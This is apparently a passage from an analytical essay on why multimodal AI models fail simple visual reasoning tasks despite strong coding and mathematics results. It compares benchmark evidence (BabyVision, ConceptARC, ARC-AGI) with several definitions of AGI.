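Tools barely reduced errors about depth. Across the four models, total failures fell from 944 to 759, but cases where a model mistook overlap in the image for alignment in space fell only from 102 to 101. In one task, a lightbulb hung near a bald man's head but some way behind him. Without tools, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered three times that the bulb would fall behind him. As an agent with tools, it measured the bulb's position to the pixel, drew a vertical line down the image and concluded that the bulb would land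 on his head. It had considered that the bulb might be hanging behind him, but dismissed the idea. Precise measurements of a flat image can't supply depth, and here they seem to have made the model more confident in a wrong answer.

On BabyVision, Python added 17 to 30 points for the leading models in April. The smaller gains with Codex fit the idea that tools help most when the answer is in the picture, but the gains with Claude Code were about as large as some on BabyVision. Guo and colleagues' own breakdown is better evidence for the idea, because agents gained about 31 points on spotting patterns, where a closer look can reveal the answer, and about 5 points on judging what someone could reach.

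Longer reasoning without tools helped less. From the lowest reasoning setting to the highest, overall scores rose by about 11 points for GPT-6 Astra, 6 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that these tasks, which people solve at a glance, don't mainly require deliberate thought. GPT-6 Astra's 11 points are still a useful gain. But on tasks about what someone could reach, it scored 22% at both the lowest and the highest setting, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59%. There were only 27 such tasks, but a gap that wide suggests the two models have different weaknesses.

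### Tests that look for failure

Researchers who want to show that models lack ordinary visual sense will naturally look for tasks that models fail. The full title of ZeroBench, a 2025 test that also appears on Moonshot's card, calls it "an impossible visual benchmark for contemporary large multimodal models". A low score on such a test says as much about how its makers chose the questions as about the models. (By July 2026 it was no longer impossible. With Python and five attempts per question, Claude Fable 5 solved 46% of it.)

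This objection applies less to BabyVision and Humanity's Sixth Sense. Both teams describe filtering their items by whether the question is clear, whether the picture is necessary and whether reviewers agree on the answer. Neither team mentions discarding items because a model had solved them. However, both chose their task types with weaknesses of current models in mind.

Human scores are the usual evidence that the questions aren't confusing or simply very hard, since people would fail such questions too. The same gap between models and people appears on an everyday task that wasn't designed to defeat models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. High human scores also limit how much of the models' failure a few bad questions can explain. One question in Humanity's Sixth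 Sense is about what caused a pile of debris, and the official answer is that nobody can tell from the picture. GPT-6 Astra suggested an earthquake and got no credit, which seems harsh, but people faced the same answer key and still scored 93.1%.

Selection also affects the human scores. Guo and colleagues kept only 522 of the 3,466 tasks their writers produced and dropped every task on which reviewers disagreed, so the remaining tasks were bound to suit people. That can't explain why GPT-6 Astra failed nearly half of the remaining tasks, but the gap between human and model scores on visual tasks in general could be much smaller than 40 points.

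Researchers could just as easily choose tests that favour models. Claude Fable 5 scored 94.8% without tools on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with figures, and most adults would probably do far worse. The evidence shows that some visual tasks are easy for nearly everyone but still hard for the best models. It does not show what share of everyday visual work those tasks make up. Estimating that share would require a test with content validity in Cronbach and Meehl's sense, with tasks chosen regardless of who finds them hard.

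## What visual failures imply about general intelligence

A model that can repair real software but can't tell whether a car would fit between two parked ones looks like a counterexample to the coding argument. People usually reason that a generally intelligent system would not fail visual tasks that nearly everyone finds easy. Since the model fails them despite doing very well on coding benchmarks, they conclude that a high coding score is not a sign of general intelligence.

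Visual reasoning failures count against the claim that skill at coding is sufficient for general intelligence. They do much less to weaken the claim that coding scores are evidence of progress, because evidence doesn't have to be conclusive. A fever is evidence of flu, for example, even though many people with a fever don't have flu.

How much a visual failure weakens the argument depends on why the model fails. If the model can't reason outside code, premise 4 is false, because the abilities it uses to write passing programs aren't general. If it reasons well but sees badly, premise 4 may still be true, and the problem is with premise 5. Comprehension and reasoning could still be central to AGI, but vision might be too, and coding benchmarks don't test it.

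### Three explanations of the same failure

One explanation for the visual failures is that reasoning in code isn't general. This view draws on Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence. Developers can improve a model's skill with training data most easily in programming, because code is plentiful and software can check it automatically. On this view, finding a simple rule in an unfamiliar diagram is a fairer test than solving a hard programming problem, because the model has had less chance to practise. GPT-4o could program nearly all of HumanEval-V's rules once a person had written them down, so its failure to find them looks like a missing ability. If this explanation is right, models should keep failing when the same puzzles are presented as text.

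Another explanation is that the models have a poor input channel, so they lose details before any reasoning begins. In a Bongard problem, the solver works out what distinguishes two groups of drawings. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, interpret earlier research on these problems to mean that the models' difficulty lies mainly in vision and not in reasoning. If this explanation is right, scores should rise sharply when text replaces the images.

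OpenAI made a related complaint about test conditions in July 2026. Its GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics but scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the score tripled once the test software kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

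The third explanation is that ability is uneven. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, scored models on ten areas of human cognition and called the result "jagged". GPT-5 earned all 10 points for mathematics but 4 of 10 for vision, with none for visual reasoning. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) adds that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, since a person with an extreme deficit in one usually has trouble functioning. People who hold this view don't need to settle whether reasoning in code is general. They expect each ability to improve at its own pace, so no single score tracks AGI.

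The general factor in text scores doesn't rule this out, because it describes how models rank against each other, not how well they do each task. The explanations can also overlap, since a model might both have a poor encoder and be weak at finding rules.

### The blind programmer

A programmer who has been blind from birth and uses a screen reader would pass none of HumanEval-V's tasks if she were given only the images and the opening lines of the functions, just as the models passed none without the images. With the human-written specifications, she would probably pass nearly all of them. Nobody would conclude from her score of zero that she can't reason, or dismiss her other programs as evidence that she can.

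So failing diagram tasks doesn't by itself show poor reasoning. But unlike her, the model receives the image, and it answers as though it had read the image correctly. She would say she couldn't see the diagram and ask someone to describe it.

A closer parallel is a programmer working from a colleague's incorrect description of the diagram. If he tells her that the numbers around the circle run clockwise when they don't, her program will fail its tests even though her reasoning is sound. A model whose encoder loses the order of the numbers is arguably in the same position.

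However, a better view of the picture would not have prevented every mistake. On HumanEval-V, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly noted that a list's length went from two to four, six and eight, but then said that the length doubled each time. A careful programmer given those lengths would point out that six isn't double four.

Researchers could sort failures by taking the model's description as given and checking whether its conclusion follows. A conclusion that follows from a false description suggests an error in perception, while one that contradicts the description suggests an error in reasoning. The check can miss cases where a model arrives at a familiar answer first and then describes the picture to match. Qwen may have done something like this when it reported four legs on a five-legged pig.

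The blind programmer also knows that she can't see. People with Anton syndrome, a rare result of damage to the visual areas of the brain, are blind but insist that they can see, and describe things that aren't there. Such a person might do arithmetic well, but nobody should rely on their description of a room. A model that confidently misdescribes a diagram has a similar fault. A sharper encoder would make the fault rarer, but wouldn't train the model to detect when it is guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues score a related weakness separately, under memory, and GPT-5 scored 0 out of 4 for avoiding made-up information.

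Blind people can reason about space. The blind programmer can find her way around a building and follow a raised maze with a fingertip. If someone tells her that a lightbulb hangs some way behind a man's head, she knows it won't land on him when it falls. So comparing a model to her doesn't excuse its failures on spatial puzzles stated in text.

### The same puzzles as text and as images

Chollet's ARC puzzles are well suited to this test. Each puzzle shows example pairs of small coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that links each pair and apply it to a new grid. Researchers can write a grid as rows of numbers, with one number for each colour. This text contains all the information in the picture but doesn't state the rule, whereas HumanEval-V's specifications probably did.

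Beger and colleagues tested three models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 such puzzles meant to be easy for people. The puzzles are built around 16 simple ideas, such as inside and outside. The models received the puzzles as text and as images, and had to return the finished grid as numbers and state the rule in words. The table shows the percentage of grids they got right on the first attempt.

| Solver | Text | Text, with Python | Image | Image, with Python |
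|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | – | – | 73.0 | – |

The human figure counts only first attempts. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) says the original study of the same puzzles reported 91% for people and 25% for GPT-4 given text input.

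A fall in accuracy from 77.1% to 5.6% on the same puzzles is strong evidence of a poor input channel. When the models worked from images, they often got the grid size wrong, and a single wrong cell makes an answer incorrect. They were better at stating the rules than at producing the grids. Working from images with Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. The figures were 23.5% and 5.8% for Gemini, and 14.4% and 6.9% for Claude.

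The text results look less impressive after the same check. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or relied on an unintended pattern, compared with about 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because Beger and colleagues couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct grids. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to take the numbers that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest. Both rules give 5 for the made-up row 3, 5, 8, but for 5, 3, 8 the correct answer is 3 and Claude's rule still gives 5.

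Chollet's argument would predict this kind of narrow solution. But the text version also encourages it, because numbers, unlike colours, have an order. The blind programmer might use the same shortcut if her screen reader read out the numbers, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested people on the text version.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much switching from text to images hurt o3's rule-finding. With text and Python, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right and stated the intended rule for about 73% of those, or roughly 55% of all the puzzles. With images, it got 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of all the puzzles, including some it got wrong. Counted the same way, the text figure must be higher than 55%, since models also stated the intended rule for some text puzzles they got wrong. Switching to images therefore lowered o3's grid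 accuracy by 46 points and its rule-finding by at least 15 points. Some of the drop in rule-finding is probably also due to perception, since it is hard to find the rule in a misread grid.

Text can be a poor input channel as well. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight models on 1,600 newly generated puzzles based on the same 16 ideas, presented as text only. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It scored 83% on puzzles about centres, but 33% on counting and 36% on judging whether things are the same or different. No vision encoder was involved, so the models may lack a firm grasp of these ideas. But a vertical line in a typed grid becomes one digit in each of several rows, separated by other digits, and a person hearing the rows read aloud one by one would also struggle to notice it.

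Each of these puzzles has ten test grids, which makes it easier to catch a rule that works only by luck. Every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If each of Qwen's rules were either right on every grid or wrong on every grid, it would have solved all ten on about 63% of the puzzles. If its errors were independent from grid to grid, it would have done so on about 1% (0.635^10). The actual figure suggests a mixture of correct rules, rules that work on most grids, and mistakes in applying rules.

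### Current ARC scores

Newer systems have made much of this evidence out of date. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning competition entry on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, scored 91.25% in December 2026, up from 24.03% a year earlier. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one competitor's system, which relies heavily on programming. Its agents, based on an open-weight model, write a program for each puzzle's rule and test it, and another agent then reviews the candidates. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard.

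This supports the coding argument, as do the gains from Python on BabyVision. Running a program that implemented the false rule would also have exposed Claude's old mistake with the growing list.

A high ARC score doesn't prove general reasoning, though. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. A model that small is unlikely to have much general ability, so developers can evidently train some skill at ARC puzzles without it, too.

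ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for because players have to discover each game's rules and goal without instructions. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. ARC Prize observed the model turning each game into logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to keep track of them.

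The scores still depend heavily on the test software. The standard version lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, while a "provider adapter" also preserves the model's reasoning behind its earlier moves.

| Model | Standard software | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

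People don't need an adapter to remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so one could count the lower score as the model's own. But a developer who sells the model with its memory attached can reasonably ask for a test of the whole system. Whether to test the model alone or with its tools is also a question for vision, since a model may be able to write a program to examine the pixels.

These results make it hard to argue that the best models of late 2026 can't find unfamiliar rules outside ordinary programming. How well those models find rules in pictures is still unknown, because Beger and colleagues tested only models from 2025. Repeating their image test with GPT-6.2 Astra would be cheap and informative. Abstract grids are also much simpler than photographs. GPT-6 Astra beat most people at the games but solved only about half of the tasks about what a scene implies, while people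 solved more than nine in ten.

### The contrast with mathematics

AI's recent results in mathematics and theoretical computer science make the visual failures look stranger. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s, in November 2026. The conjecture concerns two similar quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant stays fairly easy to compute as the table grows, but the proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the table's size.

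AI companies have models they haven't released, and the proofs may come from models that no one has tested on images. The claim that AI can settle such a problem but can't count the cubes in a stack may therefore describe two different systems.

It is fairer to compare results from a single model. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with proving the cycle double cover conjecture. Roughly, if a network stays connected when any one link is removed, then a set of loops can cover every link exactly twice. The same model scored 30.0% on Humanity's Sixth Sense. People usually draw networks to think about them, but a list of connections defines a network completely, so the model could work without a picture. The conditions may still have differed, since a research problem can justify far more computing time than a benchmark question.

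The mathematical results are strong evidence against the idea that these models reason only about code. Someone who holds that view could reply that mathematics is the field most similar to code, because both have exact statements and answers that software can check. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the Riemann hypothesis proof that Levent Alpöge obtained with Anthropic's models consists of 17.4 million lines in the programming language Lean.

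The reply has some merit, but automatic checking can't explain every case. Three computer scientists recently published a faster method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a whole network, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra generated all the main ideas and that they then verified the work themselves. The models' reasoning therefore seems to extend well beyond programming to problems that someone can state exactly in text, but a photograph of a street rarely comes with an exact statement of the problem to be solved.

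Despite this contrast, the newest models aren't weak at every spatial task. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra leads other models at building interactive 3D scenes and on a test of planning for robots. This lead doesn't show that the model matches people, but it does suggest that the remaining weaknesses are more specific than "vision" or "space".

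The uneven-ability explanation fits best. The input channel explains much of the failure on ConceptARC, but it doesn't explain why some models fail to use evidence they have already written down. The claim that reasoning in code isn't general was plausible for models that relied on narrow shortcuts in 2025, but it is much less plausible for systems that prove new theorems and learn unfamiliar games. However, uneven ability is the least demanding of the three claims, and it doesn't explain where the gaps come from.

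### One profile under several definitions of AGI

Whether a model with uneven abilities is close to AGI depends on the definition of AGI. Suppose a model programs better than nearly anyone, fails most visual tasks, and otherwise matches a well-educated adult. No current model fits this profile exactly, but this example isolates the effect of poor vision.

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score ten areas at 10 points each, and only a total of 100 counts as AGI. A model that earned 1 point for vision and full marks elsewhere would score 91 and fail. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* explains that uneven systems fail under this kind of definition because it requires parity in every area.

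The blind programmer would also fail, losing all 10 points for vision and most of the 4 for visual working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and movement because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors, but a test made of pictures depends on both. A version of the visual tasks that people could do by touch might separate the two.

Premise 5 looks rather weak under this definition. Programming isn't one of the ten areas. Comprehension and reasoning fall mainly under "reading and writing" and "on-the-spot reasoning", which carry 20 of the 100 points, or 30 with mathematics. That makes them an important part of general intelligence, but well under half of it. GPT-5 also lost more points on storing new long-term memories than on vision. Full marks for storing memories, where it scored zero, would have added 10 points to its total of 57, while full marks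 for vision would have added 6.

Equal weights are open to dispute. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could earn 9 points for speed while being unable to retain anything new, and doubts that such a system would be generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* changes the averaging instead, with an exponent p that controls how severely a weak area lowers the total. For ten areas with scores s₁ to s₁₀ between 0 and 1, a general average of this kind is

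AGI_p = ((s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the formula is the ordinary average, and the model with 1 point for vision gets 91%. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean and the total falls to 79%. With p = −1, the same model gets 53%. Choosing p means deciding how far strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, and the evidence on that is mixed for vision. With Python, the best models came close to adults on BabyVision's puzzles but made only slightly fewer errors about depth.

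ARC Prize sets a stricter standard for breadth. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Failing to learn just one visual skill that people pick up easily would disqualify a model, however well it programs. Under this definition, premise 5 would need a coding test that accounts for prior practice. ARC Prize also doesn't treat a perfect score on its own games as conclusive. According to Faisal, it plans a new benchmark for early 2027 with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

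The "Levels of AGI" that Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023 are less strict. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarises them as covering a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A "Competent" system must perform as well as the median skilled adult on most of those tasks, according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). An "Expert" system must reach the 90th percentile.

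"Most" leaves room for exceptions. If 30 of 100 representative tasks needed good vision, the model could fail all 30 and still be Competent, but if 60 needed it, failing them all would disqualify the model. Morris and colleagues also judge what a system can do and not how it does it, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes, so a model that reads a diagram by writing a program gets full credit. The same source reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that the levels treat systems as either narrow or general. A model with broad abilities but one large gap doesn't fit well in either category.

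OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This definition is the most favourable to premise 5, because software development is valuable work and much other office work consists of text. The blind programmer's employer pays her for what she can do, and the model could qualify in the same way. It isn't clear that any current model qualifies. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI published no result for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks, so the ARC scores leave the question open.

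Poor vision could still matter a great deal under OpenAI's definition because of the word "autonomous". Suppose a job has 20 steps, and one of them depends on a visual judgement that the model gets right half the time. Working alone, the model would finish the job correctly only half the time, even if it did the other 19 steps perfectly. A blind employee can ask a colleague about that step, but a model that doesn't detect its own misreading of the picture has no basis for requesting help.
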